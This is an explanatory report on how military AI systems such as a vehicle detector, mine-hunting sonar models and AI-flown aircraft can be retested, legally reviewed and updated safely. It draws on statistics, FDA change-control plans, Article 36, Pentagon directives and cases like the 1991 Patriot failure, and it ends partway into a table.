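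The conditions of use can change while the model and its settings stay the same, for example when it snows, the mission changes or a new group of analysts starts using the system. A drift alarm might detect the effect of snow, but somebody has to report a new mission or new analysts.

An approval can also become outdated when people discover something that was true all along. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), an Asser Institute paper, contains a hypothetical example. During a month-long operation, autonomous drones kill several civilians because the pattern on their traditional clothing confuses the model when seen from a certain angle. The testers had included regional clothing but not that angle. Neither the drones nor the region has changed, so a rule that requires a new review only after a change would not apply. Kwik calls this change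 in what people know an "epistemic transformation". The detector's list of triggers should therefore include the discovery of a serious fault, even in a version that passed every test.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

The amount of retesting depends mainly on how rare an error has to be. Suppose the detector must mark fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances as military vehicles. The team tests it on *n* independent sightings of ambulances and finds no such error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

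(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, the team needs about 3,000 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it tests every monthly release afresh, it needs about 36,000 trials a year. One error raises the requirement for that release to about 4,700 trials, and two errors raise it to about 6,300.

A sound detector can easily fail this test. One that marks 1 ambulance in 3,000 has an error rate one-third of the limit, but only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. An inadequate detector can also pass. If the developers submit 12 versions in a year, each with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, each version has a 5% chance of a clean result, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

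The team could spread 3,000 trials over the year, with 250 for each monthly release. If none produces an error, the average error rate of the 12 versions is probably below 1 in 1,000. But in May the analysts use only May's version, and the upper bound on its error rate from its own 250 trials is 3/250, or 1.2%.

A second check by an analyst can reduce the testing needed, but only if the team can produce detector errors deliberately, perhaps by filming ambulances covered in mud. If the analyst catches nine in ten of the detector's errors, the detector only needs an error rate below 1 in 100, which takes about 300 clean trials to show. Showing that the analyst catches that many takes about 30 detector errors, all caught. At a rate of 1 in 100, collecting 30 errors from ordinary sightings would take about 3,000 sightings, which cancels the saving. The team can't substitute easier cases, because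 an ambulance that the detector misclassifies may also be hard for a person to recognise.

### Comparing versions on the same footage

The team needs far fewer trials to find out whether May's version is better than April's, because it can run both on the same footage and look only at the vehicles where their outputs differ.

| | May finds the vehicle | May misses it |
|---|---|---|
| April finds the vehicle | 890 | 10 |
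| April misses it | 30 | 70 |

April's recall is 90% and May's is 92%. If the versions were equally good, testing each on a separate set of 1,000 vehicles would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. In the paired test, the versions differ on only 40 vehicles, and May's version finds 30 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Pairing helps because both versions are tested on the same vehicles, so neither gets an easier sample.

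Comparing a new version with its predecessor doesn't show that either is good enough, and it allows a slow decline. If the release rule accepts a version whose recall is up to one percentage point below its predecessor's, 12 releases in a year could lower recall from 90% to 78% even though each one passes. The team should therefore also compare each version with the one the official originally approved.

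Any comparison becomes less reliable if the team keeps testing on the same footage. Suppose the developers train 20 candidates, all with a true recall of 90%, and test them on the same 400 vehicles. Luck typically shifts each score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest score will average about 92.8%, although that model is no better than the others. Similar models make similar mistakes, so the real effect of choosing the top scorer once would be smaller, but it can accumulate as the team repeats the process every month.

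The rule of three fails for the same reason. If May's version marks two ambulances and the developers add similar images to the training footage until the errors stop, June's clean result shows only that the model can handle those ambulances. Separate testers could hold back some footage, use it only for the final decision and tell the developers only whether the version passed. Each pass or fail result still reveals a little about the footage, so the testers have to replace it regularly.

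### Ways to test less

Incremental certification, described earlier, relies on change-impact analysis to identify the claims that a change could affect. This analysis saves little work on a retrained model, but the team can measure some of what retraining has changed. Suppose the old and new versions process the same 10,000 unlabelled images and disagree on 200. If each image allows only one error, the team needs to label only those 200 to find out which version makes fewer errors on the whole set. The 9,800 agreements could still contain serious mistakes that nobody would check. For example, both versions would mark the green lorries that farmers have taken over.

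Regression tests, which can also include old failures that the team has fixed, take even less effort. A failed test is a good reason to stop a release, but a pass is much weaker evidence for going ahead, because the team chose the cases for their history and they don't represent what the drones will meet next month.

A simulator can produce 3,000 images of one digital ambulance in an afternoon, but they don't count as 3,000 independent trials. Their value depends on how closely simulated results follow real ones. To measure this, engineers can recreate each real scene in the simulator and calculate the correlation, *r*, between the errors in the two. With plenty of simulated runs, the team then learns about as much about the average error rate from *n* real trials as it would from *n*/(1 − *r*²) real trials without a simulator. For 300 real trials, that is equivalent to about 830 trials if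 *r* is 0.8, but only about 330 if *r* is 0.3. The correlation may change when the enemy adopts new camouflage that nobody has modelled.

### Changes approved in advance

Some companies keep retraining the software in their medical devices. In the United States, they normally need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside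 the plan may need a new application.

A similar plan for the detector might cover monthly retraining on footage of temperate farmland from the approved cameras, and changes to the confidence threshold within the range of 40% to 60%. It would not cover snow, new cameras or any use other than prompting analysts.

For every release, the plan could require a test on 1,000 newly labelled vehicles, with recall of at least 90%, precision of at least 75%, and no more than 3% of civilian buses marked as military. It could also require a short trial with analysts and a tested way to restore the previous version. The version described earlier that marked 5% of civilian buses as military would fail, so the official would have to decide what to do with it. The risk assessment would also have to consider combinations of changes, since a new threshold and new parameters might each be harmless alone but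 produce too many false boxes together.

The plan would set the limits before anyone has seen the scores and make the vague term "material change" more precise. For example, an overnight update against newly covered missile batteries would usually fall outside the plan and need a separate decision.

The analogy with medicine is weakest where the plan assumes that conditions will stay roughly the same. Unlike a tumour, an enemy that learns how the detector works may change its appearance to avoid detection, and the footage in the plan may then be out of date. Hospitals can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, while a strike may destroy the evidence. The FDA also doesn't build or use the devices it authorises, whereas a defence ministry may buy, use and approve the same detector. A military plan should therefore expire after a fixed period, and earlier if intelligence analysts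 report a new form of deception.

### When an update makes a weapon new

Changes can also reopen a weapon's legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Britain and Australia are parties to the Protocol. The United States has not ratified it but reviews weapons under its own policy.

Article 36 doesn't mention updates after adoption, so lawyers disagree about when an update makes a weapon new. On a narrow reading, a state reviews a weapon once, usually just before adopting it. Other lawyers want a review at each important decision during development. According to Kwik, many states do this, but those reviews can still end at adoption, and AI may keep developing afterwards.

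Some national rules go further. Kwik reports that Australia reviews "adaptations and modifications of existing weapons" and that Britain does so after any change in a system's use or capability. The legal scholar William Boothby offers another test, whether an upgrade changes combat performance. If the detector counts as a means of warfare, a literal reading of the British rule could require a legal review of nearly every monthly release. Reviewing none would be worse, because the model could gradually become one the lawyers had never considered.

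Some researchers argue that if a model's parameters keep changing in service, the legal review could become invalid as soon as the system is used. Kwik thinks people often overstate this concern, because altering individual parameters doesn't fundamentally change how an algorithm behaves. That seems right, and it suggests that lawyers should focus on behaviour. They could require a new review when a version recognises new kinds of target, makes more errors involving protected people, or supports a different kind of attack. Routine releases that do none of these things could rely on the earlier review.

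This would still leave out the drones that misread clothing, since their behaviour was the same before and after the deaths. Belgium's procedure comes closest to covering them, because it requires another evaluation when relevant new information appears after a review. It is uncertain whether Article 36 covers the vehicle detector, because lawyers dispute whether software that advises people is a means or method of warfare. If it isn't, Article 36 doesn't require a review of the detector, either before it is first used or after an update.

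### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It requires certain weapons to pass a review by senior officials. Under a clause that Kwik quotes, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval.

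The clause covers more than code, and Kwik reads it as a response to changes in operations as well as in the system. But it refers to a "variant" of an existing weapon, so a programme office could argue that it leaves out an important case, an unmodified weapon facing a new enemy tactic. The clause also gives no measure of a substantial difference, so it's unclear whether 12 small retrainings add up to one. Testing is a separate matter. According to a 2020 summary by the congressional analyst Kelley Sayler, which Kwik also quotes, any change to a system's operating state means testing and evaluating it again.

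The senior review wouldn't apply to the vehicle detector as analysts now use it, but it could if engineers connected the detector to a missile that selects and attacks targets by itself. Outsiders can't tell how often an update has led to a new review, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the process to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

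On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December no new version appeared to be public. The January 2023 text therefore seems to remain in force, though the Pentagon could have issued a revision without releasing it. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, worried that a rapid update could compress testing or limit commanders' judgement over the use of force.

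On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a separate memorandum on counter-drone systems that is meant to reduce repeated reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must use evidence that another part of the government has already accepted. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

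For a retrained model, the rule on repeated reviews may be circular, because the team often has to test a new version to learn whether it creates new risk. Still, avoiding duplicate work is sensible, and a base without protection from drones is also in danger, so the team could run a quick paired comparison first and do a full review only if that reveals a problem. Time-limited approvals suit AI well if someone rechecks the evidence before extending them.

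Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth, in his corrected memorandum of 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction". The memorandum also routes completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Recording the risk of delay is reasonable, but officials should record the risk of using an untested update just as carefully. The pressure for speed extends beyond counter-drone weapons and includes a 30-day deadline for deploying new commercial models.

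### Iterative Assessment

None of these rules deals well with a fault discovered only in use. Kwik proposes a method for such faults called Iterative Assessment. Under its legal part, Iterative Review, every approval is provisional. Reviewers keep collecting information after adoption and can revise their conclusions or add restrictions, such as a ban on flying the drones where people wear the clothing that causes their errors.

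In Kwik's hypothetical case, drones kill civilians during a single month. Kwik expects a formal review would probably take longer than that, so commanders also have to act on early reports. Each platoon might dismiss its own case as an accident, but combined reports would show that all the victims were local civilians. Units therefore have to share reports with each other and with their superiors. The drones could also record their inputs and outputs, as an aircraft's flight recorder does.

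At that stage, nobody would know that the clothing was responsible. Kwik argues that a reasonable commander should act on the broadest plausible explanation, which is that the fault has something to do with local civilians. The commander might ground the drones, or fly them only after surveillance has found no civilians in the area. A commander who only checked that nobody was wearing distinctive clothing would be relying on a guess. The broad response protects more people, but it means not using the drones in some places where they may have worked well.

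The same caution applies to Kwik's other invented case, in which a language model advises officers on targets. When officers write hurried requests, the model puts speed before accuracy and identifies civilians as targets. Kwik thinks the army should withdraw the system for extensive testing instead of telling officers to avoid urgent wording, because a model that responds to urgency might also respond to anger or enthusiasm. A similar argument would justify looking for other failures in the vehicle detector after one strange failure, but not necessarily withdrawing it, since analysts can still see the video.

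Kwik acknowledges that the proposal isn't a legal duty, can't prevent the first failure, and assumes that users act in good faith and have already done the required tests and reviews. It also takes time, staff and surveillance aircraft that a force may need elsewhere. Kwik cites research finding that American assessments after attacks often had incomplete data and focused on whether the strike had achieved its military objective. A force that doesn't count civilian victims won't notice a pattern among them. Because both cases are invented, they can't show how quickly a real force would spot the pattern.

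### Models that learn in the field

Re-validation is hardest for models that keep learning in the field (online learning), because their behaviour can change without a release. Kwik compares online learning to a spam filter that adapts as spammers change their methods. A detector that learned during a mission might recognise new camouflage the same evening, rather than after the next monthly release.

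But updating the model on the aircraft would require correct labels. The boxes that analysts accept could serve as labels, but analysts who trusted the detector too much would accept its mistakes, and the model would then be trained to repeat them. An enemy could also corrupt the training by showing the aircraft decoys. Ten aircraft that flew over different areas would soon carry ten different models, so testing one would reveal little about the others. After each update, the software could run a check on 200 stored images. Even if those images were a fresh random sample, a result with no errors would only rule out error rates above about 1.5%, and reusing the same images for every check would make the evidence weaker.

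The simplest answer is to prohibit online learning after deployment, one of the safeguards Kwik discusses, but the detector would then adapt more slowly. A compromise is to let the aircraft collect images and train a new version, but keep that version inactive until the team has tested it at base. This seems the better choice for a detector that contributes to targeting, because it keeps much of the benefit of online learning and leaves an approved model in use.

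The software could still make small adjustments during a flight if the team had tested the whole permitted range in advance. The team can check all 21 settings of a threshold that moves between 40% and 60% in steps of one point, but it can't check every combination of values in a model with millions of adjustable parameters.

The compromise fails for aircraft or underwater vehicles that may have to operate for weeks without contact, because nobody can approve the new version. The official would instead have to approve the method of learning, based on many trials that each cover a complete period of learning rather than a single image, including some in which an enemy supplied misleading data. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 100 periods end with an unsafe model takes about 300 periods that all end without one, and probably only a simulator could run that many.

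## Which commercial MLOps practices carry over to weapons and targeting, and which do not

A plan that permits monthly retraining still leaves the detector's team to choose how it puts each new version into service. Commercial companies have well-tried methods for doing this. The case against using them for weapons starts from six conditions on which commercial MLOps relies:

1. Errors are cheap, and people can reverse them.
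2. Users supply plenty of feedback.
3. No determined enemy is trying to make the model fail.
4. Developers can always reach the running system.
5. Developers can try a new version on a few real users before giving it to everyone.
6. One organisation owns the whole system.

A commercial MLOps practice fails in war only if it depends on one of these six conditions and that condition is missing. Keeping a copy of every training set, for instance, depends on none of them. The argument that war removes the conditions, and so makes MLOps unsafe for any system whose errors can kill, therefore goes too far. Its premises also have exceptions, both in commerce and in war.

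### Errors, feedback and enemies

The danger of a model's error depends on how much checking happens between its output and any harm. A wrong film recommendation loses a company a click, while no software release can reverse an artillery strike. If the detector draws a wrong box on the display, the analyst loses only a few seconds unless they report it as a vehicle. Most of the detector's errors are reversible if an analyst has time to check them, but almost none would be if engineers connected the same model to a missile.

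Sofia and colleagues point out that many of the methods they recommend for defence came from industries such as car manufacturing and energy, which often developed them under dependability requirements as demanding as those for military platforms. Carmakers, for example, update braking software even though a fault in it can kill.

The shortage of ground truth in war varies with the task. An object on the seabed usually stays where it is, so a diver or a second sonar pass can show whether it was a mine or a fish trap. An artillery unit often can't confirm what its target was after a strike. Even mine hunters learn much less about the mines their model missed, because they have little reason to return to water they think is clear. Labelling their data also takes work. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, a US Navy official says that learning from only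 a few examples would be ideal but isn't yet realistic, so developers still need stored and labelled data.

Frequent retraining carries over to military models because they too face opponents who adapt. Companies already retrain often in response to daily attacks by spammers and card thieves. But a card thief has to use a new trick to make money from it, and cardholders then complain, which gives the bank labelled examples. An army can test a new decoy in private and save it for the first day of an offensive. The team maintaining a target detector therefore can't wait for ordinary use to reveal the trick, and needs people who play the enemy during testing and keep inventing new deceptions.

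### Connections, users and owners

Website developers can often see a fault within minutes and replace the model on their own servers, but a drone crew may lose its link for a whole mission, possibly because the enemy cut it. Satellite links can also fail, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) describes the risk for a country whose air defence relies on a commercial satellite service.

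Yet plenty of commercial software runs on ships, cars and phones that spend long periods offline, and developers update it when the connection returns. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has looked for a database that would let unmanned systems work with slow, intermittent or blocked communications, according to its *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions*.

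A lost connection does rule out safety measures that need a live link, such as a person at headquarters switching the model off. Automatic responses to a lost link can also create a weakness. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* describes Russian drones that turn back to where they last had a stable signal. A Ukrainian unit switches its jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. If the detector returned to an older model whenever its link failed, an enemy with a jammer could choose which model it ran.

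Gradual exposure raises a different problem, because the users of a targeting aid don't bear most of the risk. If the team gives a new version to two analysts first, the people exposed to its errors are those living in the district the analysts are watching. Armed forces can instead widen the conditions of use gradually, as in tests of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter flown by AI programs. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), its team began with defensive manoeuvres against another aircraft, moved on to offensive ones and only then flew the two aircraft nose to nose. The detector's team could go from recorded footage to exercises, then to surveillance where no strike can follow, and finally to targeting.

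A company that runs its own website can change the model, the display and the servers in one afternoon. Ownership of the detector's pipeline might be divided, with one firm training the model, another building the aircraft, an army unit running the radio link and an intelligence agency owning the footage. Many commercial products have divided ownership too. A phone app, for example, depends on the phone's maker and the network operator. Several organisations can therefore share a pipeline if their contracts provide access to the data, the interfaces and the older versions. But they can't act as quickly as a single owner unless they have agreed in advance who may remove a bad version from the aircraft.

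### A/B tests and canary releases

In an A/B test, a company gives version A to some randomly chosen users and version B to others, then compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a large difference probably comes from the versions.

The literal equivalent of an A/B test for targeting would assign April's version of a detector to some districts and May's to others, then count wrongful deaths. Doctors also assign treatments at random when nobody knows which is better, but they do so with patients' consent and with a committee that watches the results and can stop the trial. An official could approve both versions of the detector, so that no district knowingly received the worse one, but residents of a war zone still couldn't consent to the test. The count of deaths would also arrive late and incomplete, so the test would probably fail as a measurement even if someone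 could justify it morally.

The team can still run an A/B test by randomly assigning analysts instead of districts. Twenty analysts could use April's version and another twenty could use May's on recorded footage whose contents the team already knows. Their decisions would show which version helps analysts more, without putting anyone outside the room at risk. The results would be a less reliable guide to how analysts would perform under fire or at the end of a night shift.

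In maintenance, an ordinary A/B test often works. Suppose an army wants to compare two versions of a model that predicts which lorry gearboxes are about to fail. It could assign 200 lorries to each version, have mechanics open every flagged gearbox and a random sample of the others, and learn which version found more worn gears for the same amount of work. If both groups keep their normal inspection dates, a missed warning leaves a lorry no worse off than it was before the army had a model.

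That safeguard matters more than whether a model is labelled "maintenance". If a model wrongly lengthens the time between inspections of a helicopter's rotor, the crew can die, so the army should treat it more like a targeting aid than a gearbox model.

In a canary release, developers give the new version to a few users first and watch for problems. An online shop with a million purchases a day might process 1% of them with new software. If the rate of failed payments among those purchases doubles from 1% to 2%, the shop will see about 200 failures that day instead of 100, and it can withdraw the software before most customers use it.

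A unit with 20 drones could run a canary release by loading May's detector on two of them, but two crews checking a few boxes a day would need weeks to notice a modest fall in precision. They might also be flying over a quiet area where nobody has hidden anything. A canary release is much better at finding technical faults. If the new version overheats the aircraft's computer or freezes the display, the crews will probably notice on the first few flights.

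So a canary release can be useful for targeting, but only for a version that has already passed every safety and performance test. Commercial developers sometimes use canary releases to replace part of that testing, but the detector's team shouldn't. For a spare-parts model, the army can simply start with one depot and compare its shortages with those of similar depots.

### Shadow running and rollback

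In shadow running, the analysts see the boxes from April's version while May's version processes the same live video and saves its boxes for later. The European Defence Agency's proposed process also includes this step. Shadow running suits targeting best of the commercial release methods, because a mistake by May's version can't reach an operator. Experts can then examine the frames where the two versions disagree. If the aircraft's computer is too small to run both models, the team can process the recorded video at base after landing.

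Shadow running can't show whether analysts would trust May's version too much, because they never see its boxes. The live video also depends on April's version. If analysts point the camera at vehicles that April's version has marked, May's version isn't tested on the footage they might have collected in response to its own boxes.

This second problem becomes severe when a model controls movement. Suppose a new flying program runs in shadow mode while the old one steers the aircraft. Once the two programs would have turned in different directions, the new one is responding to a flight it would never have produced. The team can still study its individual decisions, but they need a simulator or a supervised flight to find out whether it would have completed the manoeuvre. The difficulty hardly arises when a model predicts wear in a lorry's gearbox, since a prediction that nobody sees doesn't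 affect the wear.

Rollback means restoring the previous version after the new one causes trouble. On a website this can take seconds, and customers may not notice, so a company can release a version it has some doubts about. Rollback is also valuable for weapons because it limits future damage, but it can't undo harm that has already happened. An army usually can't take the same risk, because it may discover the fault only after someone has died.

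Restoring the old version can also be slow, because crews may have to land an aircraft or bring an underwater vehicle to the surface. The enemy may have learned to defeat the old model in the meantime. The team should therefore practise the whole procedure before release and record how long it takes.

Even in logistics, restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't reverse everything the new version has done. If the new version has ordered 5,000 unnecessary tyres, someone still has to cancel the order. A delay between the model's recommendation and the purchase would make rollback far more useful.

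### Technical debt from continuous release

Even in peacetime, continuous release can build up the technical debt that the British Ministry of Defence warns about in JSP 936, and failure becomes more likely the longer that debt lasts. Suppose a new version of the detector enters service on the first of each month and fault reports take six weeks to reach the developers. In mid-May they learn that the labels used to train April's version confused two kinds of lorry. By then May's version, trained on the same labels, is in service and June's is in training. The quickest remedy is a rule in the display software that hides some of the wrong boxes. If nobody removes that rule after the developers correct the labels, it may hide correct boxes from July's version, and few people will remember why it exists.

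Slow releases also create debt. If the team releases a year of changes together, it will have trouble finding which one caused a fault. Small releases make that search easier, provided the team finishes the repairs it has postponed. It could reserve every fourth release for repairs, or refuse to start a new version until it has dealt with every serious report about the last one.

The Ministry leaves the choice of lifecycle open because a lifecycle that suits a digital system may not suit a robotic or autonomous one. A single aircraft might therefore need more than one schedule. The team could retrain the detector monthly but change the flight-control software only after much longer testing.

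### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Caution about new releases carries its own risk, because the old version stays in use while people wait. For example, on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The fault was in ordinary software rather than machine learning, and corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

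The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for a calculation. The error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. The computer used the converted time to set the range gate, the area where the radar would next look for a missile. After eight hours the gate had shifted by about 55 metres, and after 20 hours by about 137 metres, enough for the target to fall outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, which shifted the gate by about 687 metres.

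The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia, crews left it in one place and ran it continuously against much faster missiles. In AI terms, it was operating outside the domain it was designed for.

On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing the shift, and it released corrected software five days later, on 16 February. Delivery took another ten days, which Army officials attributed to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reports, citing Army documents, that the tape reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, a day before the attack, but that the battery's crew hadn't yet installed it. The two accounts can both be true if the tape spent two days travelling within the country. Either way, faster delivery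 might have saved the 28 soldiers.

The case is weaker evidence for faster approval of new software, because a simpler remedy was available. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. The project office warned crews on 21 February that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but didn't say how long was too long. GAO calculated a limit of about 20 hours from the Israeli figures by simple proportion, but Army officials hadn't used the data to work one out. They assumed nobody would run a battery for that long.

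The detector's team can issue a precise restriction as its equivalent of a restart, such as "do not rely on this version within 50 metres of trees". A unit can receive it over a poor radio link long before a retrained model is ready.

The Patriot case also shows how caution about monitoring can delay the discovery of a fault. American commanders had portable data recorders but didn't connect them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and their recordings revealed the fault. The Americans' concern was reasonable, but they could have tested a recorder on one battery away from the front.

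Some weapons already received frequent software updates in 1991. The project office modified the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War. Crews had to shut a battery down for at least one to two hours to install each update, so even a good update left a gap in the defences.

### How quickly an enemy can force a change

The drone expert Samuel Bendett concluded that both sides in the war in Ukraine were producing new drones and new defences against drones on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development that would normally take years happening in weeks or even days.

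Events in 2026 fit that description. Ukraine had learned to shoot down most of Russia's propeller-driven attack drones, so Russia turned to faster, jet-powered ones. Russia launched about 450 of the faster drones in June and 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data seen by Reuters and cited in Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*. In a Ukrainian test in July, several interceptor drones became hard to control at high speed and others crashed. By the autumn Ukraine was intercepting a larger share of the jet drones, according to both Euronews and Muchitsch (2026), *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*.

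This adaptation shows how quickly a model's assumptions can become outdated. A detector trained on slow drones with propellers might fail on jets with a different shape, and even careful testing against the old drones wouldn't reveal the problem. But most of the adaptation involved engines, interceptors, jamming and tactics, so it doesn't show that retraining a model every week saves lives.

Bendett's range also allows a rough estimate of how much faster updates help. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage once per cycle, and the detector's team needs 30 days to notice, retrain, test and deliver a new version. The detector is then out of date one-third of the time in a 90-day cycle and always out of date in a 14-day cycle. If the team needs only five days, the detector is out of date about 6% of the time in the 90-day cycle and 36% in the 14-day cycle.

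The gain from speed disappears if the new version is bad, so the team has to decide how long to test an urgent update. Suppose drones film ten newly covered missile launchers a day. The old detector finds three of them. The new one finds eight if it is sound, but only one if it has a hidden fault, and a week of testing would reveal the fault. If the new version is sound, the week's delay costs 7 × 5 = 35 detections. If it is faulty and the unit would take 30 days to notice, immediate release costs 30 × 2 = 60 detections. With *q* as the probability of a fault, the test is worthwhile when

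60*q* > 35(1 − *q*), so *q* > 37%.

On these numbers, a team that thinks its update is probably sound should release it immediately. But if the unit would take 90 days to notice the fault, the loss rises to 180 detections and the test becomes worthwhile when *q* exceeds about 16%. Good monitoring therefore makes fast release safer. This calculation includes only missed launchers, and the case for waiting a week is much stronger if the fault might cause the detector to mark buses as military vehicles.

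### Project AMMO and the search for mines

The US Navy already updates some models faster than the monthly detector. Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) builds a pipeline for models that recognise mines in sonar images from underwater drones. The Navy turned to DIU in 2022 because its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to new surroundings and enemy attacks, according to Verdict (2024). DIU chose five commercial companies to supply the pipeline's components. Captain Cameron Chen said in a conference presentation that the workflow includes tracking experiments, checking a model's performance, recording its lineage and monitoring models in use on the drones.

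Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg in 2024 that putting a new model on the drones used to take six months and now took less than a week. Some of the time was saved because the Navy can send a model to a surfaced drone instead of lifting the drone out of the water. Fast retraining matters here even without an enemy, because a mine on sand looks different from one on rock or among debris.

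Alex Campbell, who led DIU's work with the Navy, said the technology had helped to halve the time needed to search the seabed. Missions were two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors. Sailors still reviewed the drones' images before the Navy declared an area clear.

These figures measure speed and labour. Bloomberg gives no rate of missed mines or false alarms, and a faster search could be more dangerous. If a new model finds 90 of every 100 mines where the old one found 95, the number left for ships to hit doubles, however quickly the model reached the drone. The sailors' review would catch many false alarms, but it would catch missed mines only if the sailors also saw images the model had not flagged.

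Poor recognition near the coast is another reason to ask for those rates. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for proposals from small companies, says that recognition gets worse there and that software has trouble telling targets from marine life. An enemy who knew this could lay mines in those waters. The drones had taken part in exercises in the Indo-Pacific, but exercises can't show how the models would perform against an enemy studying them.

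The programme is still growing. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that an award to Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, extended the work beyond mine hunting. Baird Maritime's *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system* describes a later contract worth up to $99.7 million. Campbell also told Bloomberg that the Navy was exploring whether the technology could identify enemy ships and aircraft. The pipeline might transfer to that task with few changes, but the evidence about errors in mine hunting would not. Sailors have time to examine the image of a stationary mine, while a commander may have only seconds to decide about an approaching aircraft.

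### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A team updated its software even faster, although a mistake could kill the crew within seconds. The aircraft can imitate how other planes handle, and two research programmes used it to test AI pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. One was Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the AI pilots went from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real one in less than three years.

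The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which ran the other programme, said the aircraft made 12 such flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes. An official on the AFRL team said the team could also update an AI pilot with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. The opponents on these flights were simulated.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at about 1,900 kilometres an hour, a speed that covers that distance in little more than a second. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This figure does not measure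 how many faults the changes removed or introduced.

Human pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the AI independently of it, though they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had a safety trip system, which the official from AFRL considered key to testing quickly. The engineers could change the AI pilot within hours because other protections stayed in place to contain its mistakes. This seems the most useful lesson for other programmes. The detector's team could retrain its model often while changing the altitude warning, the limits on use and the off switch rarely and carefully.

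The team also tested whether the AI pilots obeyed rules. DefenseScoop quotes a Pentagon summary that lists protection against collisions and unsafe manoeuvres among the safety requirements. The ethical requirements included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Software can check many of these rules from positions, speeds and angles, but it can't determine in the same way whether a vehicle on the ground belongs to a farmer. Success with the X-62A's rules therefore doesn't show that engineers can write equally firm limits for target recognition.

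The flights don't show that the AI would win in combat. The Pentagon didn't tell DefenseScoop whether the AI had beaten the human pilot, and the pilot was a colleague in a carefully planned test. A real opponent could jam the aircraft's sensors or exploit habits seen in earlier fights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's comparisons, but added that this was true of the test as DARPA had structured it.

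Kendall also argued that a person who tries to intervene in such a fight will lose, because people react too slowly. If he is right, an air force could not rely in combat on the pilot intervention that made rapid updating safe at Edwards. The automatic limits would remain and could still prevent a collision. For anything those limits don't cover, the air force would need much stronger evidence about each new version before flying it without a pilot on board.

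### Which practices transfer

The table separates targeting from routine logistics and maintenance. Where a maintenance error could cause a fatal accident, such as in deciding when to inspect a helicopter's rotor, the conditions for targeting are the safer guide.

| Practice | Targeting | Routine logistics and maintenance | Reason or condition |
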